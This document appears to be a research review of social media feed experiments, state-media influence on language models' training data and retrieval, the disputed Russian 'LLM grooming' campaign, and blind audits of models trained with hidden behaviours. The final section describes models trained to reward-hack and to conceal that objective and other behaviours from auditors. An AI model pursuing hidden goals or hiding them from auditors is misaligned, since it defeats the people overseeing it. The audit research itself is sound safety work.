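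Guess and his co-authors had partly anticipated the objection by acknowledging in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues answer that this caveat isn't enough when the control condition changes partway through the experiment. According to the London School of Economics (LSE), Guess and his co-authors did not know that Meta had made the emergency changes. They had preregistered their experiment, but platforms do not register significant changes to their algorithms. A company that knows researchers are studying it could change its algorithm to look better, although Bagchi and colleagues don't claim that Meta did so.

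### Switching the algorithm on at X

Philine Widmer of the Paris School of Economics and three other economists and political scientists suspected that an algorithm might have a lasting effect when people first encounter it, and that the Meta experiment had missed this, PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) reports. To test the idea, they needed people who were not already using an algorithmic feed.

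This was possible on X without the company's help because users could choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the survey company YouGov recruited active US users in July 2023 and paid them to stay on a randomly chosen feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who completed the final survey, 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment and 1,206 the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of both starting to use the algorithmic feed and giving it up.

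The table shows how the four groups answered at the end. The first row is the average score for whether people prioritised issues Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The other rows give the share of people who held a view or followed an account.

| Outcome | Chronological before, chronological during | Chronological before, algorithm during | Algorithm before, algorithm during | Algorithm before, chronological during |
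|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning on X's feed algorithm moved opinion to the right by 4.7 points on priorities, 5.5 on the Trump investigations and 7.4 on Zelensky. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm held views similar to those of people who had used it all along. Turning it off had no measurable effect. Neither change affected affective polarization or party identification, so the result doesn't contradict the Meta experiment on those measures.

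The posts the algorithm showed people are part of the explanation. For participants who installed a browser extension, the researchers collected the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds and labelled them with the open-weight model Llama 3. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Posts from news organisations made up 11.3% of the algorithmic feed, compared with 26.7% of the chronological one, while posts from political activists made up 27.3%, compared with 21.5%. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by about two to one in both feeds. The algorithmic feed was therefore more conservative than the chronological one, but a reader of the "For you" tab wouldn't necessarily have seen a conservative feed.

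Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the tilt arises because the algorithm promotes posts that attract reactions, which in this setting happened to be more conservative. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. An earlier study also found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the platform. Musk's ownership therefore can't be the whole cause, but the experiment doesn't show which feature of the ranking produces the tilt.

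### Removing a system and never having had it

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off to its effect on whom people follow. A user who sees a conservative activist's posts in the algorithmic feed may start following the activist. Switching the algorithm off doesn't undo the follow, so the activist's posts will still appear in the chronological feed.

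They found evidence of this in the chronological feeds that users would have seen at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts in these feeds was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed (95% interval 2.6 to 15.5). There was no such difference before the experiment.

The general problem is easier to see in symbols. Let Y(past, present) be a person's opinion, depending on whether they used the algorithm in the past and whether they use it now. The algorithm's full effect, compared with never having had it, splits into two parts:

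Y(on, on) − Y(off, off) = [Y(on, on) − Y(on, off)] + [Y(on, off) − Y(off, off)]

The Meta experiment measured the difference between keeping the algorithm and removing it, which leaves out any effect that remains after removal. Suppose an algorithm has moved support for a policy from 40 to 46 points over five years, and support drops to 45.8 after three months without it. The removal test would measure an effect of 0.2 points, when the full effect is 6.

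Ablation works well on a language model because each new request starts without memory of the last, so a line deleted from Grok's instructions had no further influence. But people remember what they have read, keep the accounts they follow and may already have repeated the opinion to friends. In the network model of edited posts in the previous section, average opinion drifts back once the AI tool is gone, but the X experiment gives some reason to doubt that this happens, at least over seven weeks.

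Guess had raised a similar caveat about his own experiments. He told Grossmann that three months was long for an experiment in political communication, but that some people had already been using the platforms for more than a decade.

The accounts people follow are a less certain explanation for the null result on Facebook. If posts from those accounts were keeping users' opinions in place, reducing those posts should have changed their opinions. The experiment on like-minded sources reduced such posts by a third and detected no change. Opinions may persist after the posts that shaped them are gone, or Facebook's algorithm may have had little political effect in the first place. A removal test can't distinguish these two explanations because both predict the same result.

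### How strong the evidence from X is

The estimated effect of switching the algorithm on is based only on the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed. With about 600 people in each group, the formula from the first section gives a smallest detectable effect of 0.16 standard deviations, which is larger than the 0.12 found on a combined index of all the policy and news questions. The researchers improved their precision by adjusting for what they knew about participants beforehand. The resulting interval, 0.04 to 0.21, implies that the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.12.

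If the true effect were 0.06, the chance of a significant result would have been about 30%. Only estimates above about 0.085 would have counted as significant, so any significant result would have overstated the effect. The published figure is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

Several of the individual results also had p-values near 0.02. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the feed had no effect, and when researchers test many outcomes, a few will fall below 0.05 by chance. Gauthier and colleagues dealt with this by combining the questions into one index, which had a p-value of 0.004. A strict correction for the seven composite outcomes, in each of the two directions, would require a p-value below about 0.0036, which the index narrowly misses. That correction is stricter than necessary because the outcomes overlap. The effects on priorities,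 Trump and Ukraine also all point the same way. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but a replication would be very informative.

The two effects differ from each other, which does not follow merely from one being significant and the other not. The group that switched the algorithm off was three times as large as the group that switched it on, and its estimated change on the index was 0.017 standard deviations, with a margin of roughly 0.045 either way. This rules out a move to the left as large as the move to the right among people who switched the algorithm on. On the published figures, the gap between the actual result and a symmetrical one is about 2.9 times its standard error.

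A harder problem is that the two groups may respond differently to the algorithm. X defaults to the algorithmic feed, so people on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for hard news. The researchers got similar results after reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics, but they acknowledge that they could not rule out differences in personality. For example, someone who dislikes being steered might choose the chronological feed and also react differently to the algorithm.

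Many of the chronological users had probably used the default feed before, so the experiment doesn't quite compare the algorithm with never having had it. If earlier exposure has a lasting effect, these users should already have carried some of it, which makes the 0.12 puzzling. The 0.12 may be only what another seven weeks added, or the 2023 algorithm may have promoted different content from the one they had left.

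There is less evidence on followed accounts than on opinions. Only 2,387 participants shared their account names, and 556 of those had started on the chronological feed. The share who followed any conservative account rose from 8.0% to 11.7%, a difference of about ten people. In the last column of the table, people who gave up the algorithm followed conservative accounts about as often as people who kept it. This fits the explanation, but it would also be expected if the algorithm had no influence on whom they followed.

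The researchers did not switch anyone to the algorithmic feed and then back. Doing so would test the explanation directly, by showing whether people whose views had moved would move back after several weeks on the chronological feed. The surveys ended while participants were still on their assigned feeds. Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid notes that it is unknown whether the effect persists, intensifies or fades over the long term.

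She also warns that X's algorithm is opaque and constantly changing, so the results could be different today. The data were collected in the summer of 2023, a year before Musk endorsed Trump. The effect appeared mainly among Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views were largely unaffected. The researchers expect a smaller effect among people who rarely use X.

Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, puts X's reach at about 21% of US adults, or 54 to 55 million people. The 4.7-point shift in priorities can't be applied to all of them, because it describes people who switched from a chronological feed, and only 24% of the participants had been using one. The algorithm had either already affected the other users or never affected them, and the experiment can't show which.

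### Changing one ingredient of a feed

A chronological feed is a convenient comparison because everybody understands the rule, which Guess told Grossmann was one reason for choosing it. But it isn't neutral, since it favours accounts that post often, and on Facebook it showed people more untrustworthy content. Companies may also leave part of the ranking system running. Before the results came out, Eckles wondered whether a first stage would still filter out spam, which would affect what the experiment measured.

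Other researchers have compared social media with no social media by paying people to deactivate their accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment that found less political polarization among people who left Facebook in 2018. They suggest that their own explanation fits this result, since people who leave the platform also stop seeing the accounts they followed. Cunningham is sceptical of the 2018 result. The experiment combined several measures into an index, and much of the effect came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand a party's point of view. Without that question, the effect was half as large and no longer statistically significant. People who leave Facebook see less news there, which doesn't have to change how they feel about the other party.

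Piccardi and colleagues tested a narrower change in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), keeping X's algorithm but moving one kind of post. In a 10-day experiment during the 2024 presidential campaign, a browser tool intercepted the feeds of 1,256 participants, and a language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. The tool then moved those posts up or down. This shifted participants' feelings about the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, with no detectable difference between the parties.

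Ten days of reranking changed a measure that had not detectably changed after three months without Facebook's algorithm or seven weeks on X's feed. One likely reason is that reranking a single kind of post isolates its effect, while replacing a whole feed changes many things at once, and those changes may cancel out. For example, a chronological feed on Facebook showed people fewer like-minded posts but more untrustworthy ones.

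The result shows that making hostile posts more or less prominent in a feed can affect people's feelings. It doesn't show what X's own algorithm does to opinion, because the researchers chose how far to move the posts. Estimating that effect would also require knowing how much hostile content X's algorithm adds compared with a specified alternative.

### With and without the company

Experiments on how a platform's features affect people generally require the platform's collaboration, which is rare, according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics. When a company cooperates, researchers get a large sample and exact records of what each person saw. Meta could simply give participants the chronological feed, and the experiment could detect effects about a quarter as large as the one on X.

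Meta's cooperation also raised doubts about the research's independence. According to University College Dublin, where one of the critics works, Meta funded the 2020 study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, although the study states that the company had no right to approve the results before publication. Munger's *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* quotes Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, who judged the work rigorous and trustworthy but titled his assessment *Independence by permission*. The emergency measures suggest a more practical difficulty than bias, because even researchers inside the project apparently didn't know that the algorithm had changed.

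Gauthier and colleagues worked independently of X, which made their study less precise. Most participants reported for themselves whether they had stayed on their assigned feed, and 85% said they had done so always or most of the time. The researchers could check those who ran the browser extension, and found 89% on the right feed. The sample was too small to reliably compare effects among different kinds of user. Ramón Salaverría, a journalism professor at the University of Navarra, considers the study's independence a strength, but X could have changed its algorithm during the seven weeks without the researchers knowing.

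Their method also depended on X letting users choose a chronological feed and keep it. If X removed that option, nobody outside the company could repeat the experiment in the same way. The reranking tool doesn't need the option, but it works in a browser and measures a feed the researchers have altered, so it can't replace an experiment on the platform's own settings.

Neither approach has produced the comparison needed to determine whether feed algorithms have lasting effects on opinion. A company could make that comparison by giving a random share of new accounts a chronological feed from sign-up, keeping it that way for several years, and surveying both groups. It would also have to publish the date of every significant change to its algorithm. Outsiders can't run this test because they don't control what new users see first.

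## State media in the training data of commercial models

Outsiders can't measure the effect of a commercial model's training text by deleting part of it, as researchers did with one guideline in Grok's instructions, and they seldom know what that text contained. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, argue that state media control already makes the answers of ChatGPT and Claude more favourable to governments that control their press. They believe that this influence has so far been indirect and unintentional. A government that fills its country's internet with approved articles and censors criticism also changes the pages that AI companies later collect.

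The article appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 and combines six studies, five of them about China. Waight and colleagues write that no single study is decisive, because each result has other, possibly more benign, explanations. They use each study to weaken alternative explanations that another leaves open.

### State-written text in an open training set

The researchers began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier work had traced to scripts from China's central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They looked for this text in CulturaX, a public training set built from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that many AI developers use. The Chinese part of CulturaX has about 189 million documents.

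A program counted how many runs of five consecutive words two documents shared and scored the overlap from 0 to 1. The researchers treated a score of 0.2 or more as a match. To check that threshold, two assistants read pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One found signs of copying between the documents or from a common source in 86% of the pairs, and the other found them in 95%.

About 3.1 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, or 1.64%, matched state media. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3% to 24% depending on the keyword, while documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. When the same procedure was run with a similar number of Chinese Wikipedia articles, only 0.13% of the CulturaX documents matched, about a twelfth as many.

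Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news website. The largest source, a website belonging to the Communist Party's Beijing committee, supplied 4,059 of the 3.1 million. The ten largest sources also included a biotech company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading novels. Because official language had spread to so many other sites, a developer who blocked government websites would still have collected most of it.

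This study leaves open whether commercial models trained on the same text, since OpenAI and Anthropic may have filtered out pages that CulturaX kept.

### What memorised phrases prove

Language models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training text, so outsiders can test whether particular text was included. Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web pages, and 1,000 that were typical of the other pages. They gave the first ten words of each phrase to five GPT and Claude models and compared each model's ending with the real one.

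The researchers allowed small differences between the model's ending and the real one, and counted an ending as memorised if its edit distance was below 0.4. They checked this cut-off against human judgement. The edit distance is the number of characters that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn the model's ending into the real one, divided by the length of the longer ending. For example, if the longer ending has 20 characters and five changes are needed, the distance is 0.25.

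The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, a rate at least as high as for ordinary phrases. These percentages don't measure how much of the training data came from the state. Models memorise only a small part of their training data, and they memorise more when a phrase recurs often, so the researchers chose phrases that recur. A model's failure to complete a phrase also wouldn't prove that the phrase was absent from its training data.

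A model might also guess the ending of a formulaic phrase without having memorised it. The researchers estimated that the state-coordinated phrases were harder to predict than the common web phrases. But one phrase that a model completed perfectly was a slogan about following Xi Jinping's thought, strengthening the "Four Confidences" and achieving the "Two Upholds", which the model could have learned from a school essay or a company newsletter. To test for whole articles in the training data, the researchers repeated the exercise with randomly chosen three-sentence passages from widely reprinted scripts, and some models recited some of these too.

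A model's ability to recite a text is good evidence that the text was in its training data, but no evidence that the text changed its opinions, since a model can recite a slogan and still criticise the party that coined it.

### Further training of a proxy model

The direct test would be to retrain a commercial model without state-coordinated text, but outsiders lack the money and the training details. Even the company would struggle to remove the material, because so much of it sits on unrelated websites. The company also could not restore criticism that censors deleted before anyone archived it.

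Waight and colleagues therefore used a proxy, Llama 2 13b, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They gave separate copies up to 64,000 additional Chinese documents from one of three sources:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
- general web pages from CulturaX, without any that matched state-coordinated text

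The researchers then trained every copy on the same English instructions so that it could answer questions, and asked the copies 144 political questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a copy trained without the Chinese documents. The model retrained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time.

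All three sources made the model more favourable to China, but scripted news had the largest effect. This difference suggests that the effect does not come only from training on Chinese text in general. The original model and the copy trained on general web pages answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. The copy trained on unscripted state media answered no and called the system a hybrid. The copy trained on scripted news gave the answer that China was a democracy.

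The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, and the difference within a pair could be slight. The experiment also differed from commercial training in ways that may make it overstate or understate the effect. Every Chinese document given to this copy of Llama was scripted, whereas roughly one in 60 in CulturaX matched state-coordinated text. The articles also came at the end of Llama's training, and later material usually has more influence on a model. On the other hand, CulturaX contains about 48 times as many matching documents as the experiment used. The researchers repeated the test on Llama 3.1, but tests on small models cannot show how a much larger one responds to an unknown mixture of training data.

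The experiment shows that state-scripted text can cause this slant. The audits of GPT and Claude address whether it has done so in a product that people use.

### The same questions in Chinese and English

A model's answers in a given language draw more heavily on training text in that language. In the Llama experiment, scripted news affected answers in simplified Chinese most, followed by traditional Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which share progressively fewer characters with simplified Chinese. If state-coordinated text has influenced commercial models, their answers should therefore be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

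Waight and colleagues chose English as the baseline partly because English and Chinese share few tokens, the chunks of text that models process. English also dominates the training data, and earlier research suggests that models use it as an internal reference language. English answers should therefore depend least on Chinese state media.

Answers in English are still an imperfect stand-in for those of a model that was never trained on state media. In the Llama experiment, English answers also shifted somewhat, so comparing the two languages may understate the effect. But English-language writing about China has its own slant, and if it is unusually critical, part of the gap comes from that slant.

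In the main audit, GPT-3.5 answered the same political questions in both languages. The researchers translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing which had come from the Chinese question. They chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, about what chance would produce, for questions about other subjects. This suggests that GPT-3.5 wasn't simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

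The researchers then used GPT-4o and Claude Opus as judges in a larger version of the test. The judges chose the Chinese answer about China in 72.6% of pairs from GPT-3.5, 84.0% from GPT-4o, 68.8% from Claude Sonnet and 88.2% from Claude Opus. Correcting the judges' errors with a sample of human ratings barely changed the results.

Models may answer more favourably about China in Chinese because ordinary Chinese people write warmly about their country, rather than because of state media. One reply is the Llama experiment's comparison of scripted and unscripted news. Another is that several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, which patriotism doesn't readily explain. Those answers might instead reflect Chinese public opinion about the two countries, but censorship and state media shape that opinion too.

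The questions in this audit, such as whether a leader is a dictator, were the researchers' own. To see whether the gap appears with ordinary questions, they took 822 prompts about Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations people shared in return for free access to ChatGPT's models. They added 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer websites. Again, all the models they tested gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

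WildChat also provides rare evidence of how often people ask about such subjects. Extrapolating from a hand-checked sample, the researchers estimated that about 1.7% of its Chinese conversations opened with a question or request about Chinese politics. Of the 98 such conversations in the sample, 46 asked for a piece of writing, often for school or work, and 29 asked for information or an opinion. A favourable slant could therefore reach many people through essays and reports that ChatGPT users share with others. But people who volunteer their chats for research aren't a random sample of users, and some contributed many conversations.

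Everything so far concerns only China. If the gap comes from something specific to China, such as its size or the way companies train models in Chinese, the argument about state media control does not hold in other countries.

### Thirty-seven countries compared by press freedom

The last study looked for the same pattern in 37 countries that each hold at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. This restriction matters because most of a model's Turkmen training text comes from Turkmenistan, whereas its Spanish text comes from many governments and newspapers. The researchers asked four GPT and Claude models roughly 134 questions about each country's institutions and leaders, in English and in the national language. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, which Reporters Without Borders compiles.

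Models were more favourable to the government in the national language when the country had less press freedom. In the freest countries, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or the national-language answers were somewhat more critical. China isn't among the 37 countries, so the result tests the theory separately from the Chinese case.

The evidence is a correlation across 37 countries, and asking more questions doesn't increase that number. Countries with little press freedom also tend to be poorer and have less text online, and a model that writes a language badly might give bland, polite answers. The researchers left out languages that the models handled too poorly. They also asked the same models, in the same languages, about the United States and China, and the pattern didn't appear, which is evidence against general politeness as the explanation. Using Spanish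 or Chinese instead of English as the baseline gave similar results, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese.

None of these checks shows that press control caused the difference. The case for a causal link depends on the Chinese studies, which found state media text in a training set and showed that it can bias a model's answers.

### How far the six studies add up

Combining imperfect studies can produce strong evidence if their weaknesses differ. In the arithmetic of probability, each result multiplies the odds of a theory:

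odds afterwards = odds beforehand × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃ …

A result's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if a theory is true than if its rival is. Suppose three results each have a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of the theory that state media tilts the models. If the results are independent, together they multiply the odds of that theory by 27. If a single flaw could have produced all three, the second and third add almost nothing, so the combined factor stays near 3.

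The six studies share some methods. AI judges scored the answers in four of them, several used similar questions, and the comparisons between languages all start from English. The human ratings and alternative baselines make it less likely that one of these choices produced every result. Ordinary patriotism might explain the results of the Chinese audits, but it does not easily explain the Llama experiment or the differences between countries.

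The most serious remaining alternative explanation is post-training. Companies may train their models to give frank political answers mainly in English, and that training may carry over poorly to other languages. This could account for part of the gap in all the commercial audits. It doesn't rule out the theory, though, because where post-training is weak, a model's answers must still come from another source, most obviously the training text in the language of the question.

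Without access to the models, the researchers showed that state control of the media probably makes some commercial models more favourable to some governments. They didn't show how much of the 75.3% preference for Chinese answers state-coordinated text explains, or how large the slant would be if companies removed that text. A rough comparison suggests that this indirect influence is weaker than direct control. When the researchers compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company that China's government regulates, DeepSeek gave the more pro-China answer to 99% of the questions.

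The slant is a strong candidate for structural influence because it recurs across four models, two companies and real users' questions. Most of the Chinese audits date from 2023 and 2024, but Waight and colleagues have repeated three of the six studies with newer models on a companion website. If a company translated every question into English behind the scenes, a future audit might find no gap between languages. The slant would then be harder to see, but any influence that had already reached the English answers would remain.

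Nobody measured what readers believed. The article cites trials in which chatbots persuaded people, but most such trials instruct the model to argue for a side. An answer slightly more favourable to the Communist Party than its English equivalent may change little, especially for someone in China who would otherwise have read the same claims in a newspaper. It might have more effect on a Chinese speaker abroad who would otherwise have read an independent source. The effect in each case needs to be compared with what the reader would have believed without the chatbot. A randomised trial could test both cases by showing Chinese readers one of the two versions of each answer and then asking their opinions.

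### When a chatbot retrieves state media

State media can reach a chatbot's answers through web search as well as through training. Many products now search the web and write from the pages they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A newly published page can affect a search-based answer the same day, while a change in training data affects users only after the company releases a new model.

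*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) assembles 118 million articles from the websites of state media in 136 countries and 114 languages, extracted from FineWeb, a family of public training sets. Its definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as government-controlled outlets.

State media made up 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones, but only 0.2% of Chinese pages. The Chinese figure is far lower than the 1.64% from CulturaX because Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues counted copied language on any site. Only 12% of the CulturaX matches came from known government or news sites, so matches from those sites also make up about 0.2% of its Chinese documents. The agreement may be partly luck, as the two teams used different training sets and lists of websites.

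Among the English state media pages, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The late jump happened mainly because independent broadcasters began to block web crawlers. These figures use each outlet's 2025 classification for every year. With the 2022 classifications, the share rose from 33% to 82%. All state media together made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025.

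Li and colleagues also tested retrieval, using 720 questions about which country owns a disputed territory. Four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, answered with no documents, with Wikipedia articles or with state media articles. Retrieving a country's state media moved the answers towards that country's claims, and the English articles that governments aim at foreigners had the strongest effect. Wikipedia articles raised agreement with Wikipedia's own account of ownership in seven of eight settings, while state media articles reduced it in eight of 16 settings and raised it in two.

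Answers that drew on the media of every country claiming a territory were more consistent across languages than answers that drew on one country's media, but they also agreed least with Wikipedia.

This experiment can identify a cause more clearly than the training studies because the researchers could change the documents while keeping the model the same. However, it used a fixed collection of documents instead of the live web, where a commercial search engine applies its own ranking rules and may place a state outlet below dozens of others. The results show the effect state media can have once a system retrieves it, but not how often commercial products retrieve it.

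### The dispute over the Pravda network

Waight and colleagues describe unplanned influence. Researchers have alleged that Russia's "Pravda" network was planned to influence AI models, but its success is disputed. The network, which is unrelated to the newspaper *Pravda*, consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

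In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", meaning publishing text in bulk so that large language models will absorb and repeat it. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the group's article about the report in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, uses the cautious phrase "potential intent" to describe the motive.

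The main evidence that the network was targeting chatbots is its large output and small readership. The Decoder reports that investigators counted more than 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024, yet one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. A publisher who wanted human readers would probably have given up or changed course. But propaganda agencies also publish in bulk to impress the officials who pay them, so the mismatch doesn't prove that chatbots were the target.

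The best-known evidence of an effect comes from NewsGuard, which in March 2025 tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods about a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test, run the following month, that found a much lower rate.

| | NewsGuard, March 2025 | Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 |
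|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok) |
| Material | 15 false stories from the network | 13 prompts, 5 of them from NewsGuard's report |
| Answers that repeated or backed a false claim | 33% | 5% (21 of 416) |
| Answers that cited a Pravda site | not comparable | 8% (34 of 416) |

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters. They also object to its grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. Without the full prompts and scoring rules, outsiders can't tell how much each choice contributed to the gap between 33% and 5%.

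The rival explanation is a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for a claim about a particular laboratory in Armenia may find only a Pravda site's copy of the story. Chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, all to narrow questions of this kind, and in no answers about three broader claims that the mainstream press had already debunked. Only four of the 34 used a Pravda link to support the false claim. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced citations in answers to all kinds of questions.

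A lack of other sources does not rule out a deliberate campaign, because someone who seeded the web on purpose would also succeed most easily where nobody else had written anything. The lack of sources would explain why a chatbot picks up an article, and the campaign would explain why the article exists. Lawfare also treats the two explanations as compatible. It attributes some chatbot failures to propaganda that its makers had passed through so many websites that it seeped into search results, and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target data voids, but they think it unlikely here because the network copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

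Some of their results are also hard to explain by data voids. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the answers that backed a false claim, but almost all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, so cited Pravda pages do not explain most of Gemini's false answers. Gemini may have learned the claims in training, found them on other sites, or agreed with the question.

The sample was also small. The 416 answers came from 13 prompts, which each chatbot answered eight times, and three of the chatbots hardly varied their answers. Thirteen prompts are enough to show that a widely reported figure of 33% doesn't hold for every set of questions, but not to establish a general rate of 5%.

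Reports have also confused training with retrieval. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions training data in its headline, but it quotes NewsGuard accusing the network of infiltrating "the retrieved data" of chatbots. A chatbot's citation of a Pravda page is evidence of retrieval, but showing that the page was in the model's training data would require a test with web search switched off or a memorisation test like the one on Chinese phrases.

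NewsGuard's later work also suggests that retrieval is part of the problem. Mezha reports that in a later 2025 audit of false claims in general, chatbots repeated them 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard's Mackenzie Sadeghi attributed the rise to live web search, since chatbots that had once declined to answer now searched for sources to cite. If she is right, the companies could reduce the problem by changing how their products choose sources, without retraining the models.

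UTS (2025) published an informal retest from November 2025 that its author called anecdotal. The retest found no Pravda links, and ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of NewsGuard's false stories. The companies may have blocked the network after the publicity, or other websites may have published corrections where there had been little other coverage. In either case, the original result for those stories would have reflected temporary conditions, though the models could still rely on whatever page exists when coverage is sparse.

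Counting links to known Pravda sites can miss the same propaganda elsewhere. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages by whether they supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of flagged outlets missed most of the supporting results because mainstream sites also carried such content. Having a language model read each page worked better but was still unreliable. The best model scored 0.73 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, and smaller models often mistook an article about a narrative for one that endorsed it. An audit of grooming therefore has to examine an answer's claims as well as its citations.

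Testing whether state media in the training data affects a model's answers requires a developer's help. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the developers of TildeOpen, a multilingual model, removed sanctioned Russian outlets and the Pravda network from its training data, citing the NewsGuard audit. A developer in that position could train a second, smaller copy without the filter and ask both models the same questions with web search off. If only the unfiltered copy repeated the network's stories, the effect on that model would be clear. Proving that the network's owners intended this effect would take evidence from the people who run the sites, such as instructions, contracts or messages.

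## Blind audits of models with a planted bias

When an audit finds no slant in a commercial model, outsiders can't tell whether the model has none or the audit missed it. Researchers can measure how often audits miss a slant by testing them on models whose slant they already know. They train a hidden tendency into an ordinary model, give the model to auditors who don't know what the tendency is, and count how often the auditors identify it. They call the altered model a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

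A blind audit is easy to spoil by accident. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), the auditor was an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, that could send inputs to a medical prediction model and read its scores. The researchers planted the flaw inside the tool that handled these requests, so a careless error message could have revealed it. They hid such details and checked, for all 32 models, that a flawed model replied in the same form as its clean counterpart.

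### Four human teams, then an automated auditor

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues, describes the best-known blind audit of a language model. The researchers trained a model to pursue reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring, then trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. According to Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), direct questioning never revealed the objective under realistic conditions, but tools that examine a model's internal activity could recover it.

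Four teams and one model are too few to show how much each kind of access helps, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the test. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI auditor and built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours resemble a political slant, such as scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws, or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

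The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations that displayed it and through documents that described it. The models often revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, using a weaker and a stronger method. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

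With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs, but the rate varied widely between behaviours. It succeeded in 60 of 64 runs on the models that withheld information from users who might harm animals, but in only 1 of 16 on one version of the model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The animal-welfare behaviour shows up in ordinary conversation, while the scepticism appears only when someone asks about particular legislation.

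### What each level of access allows

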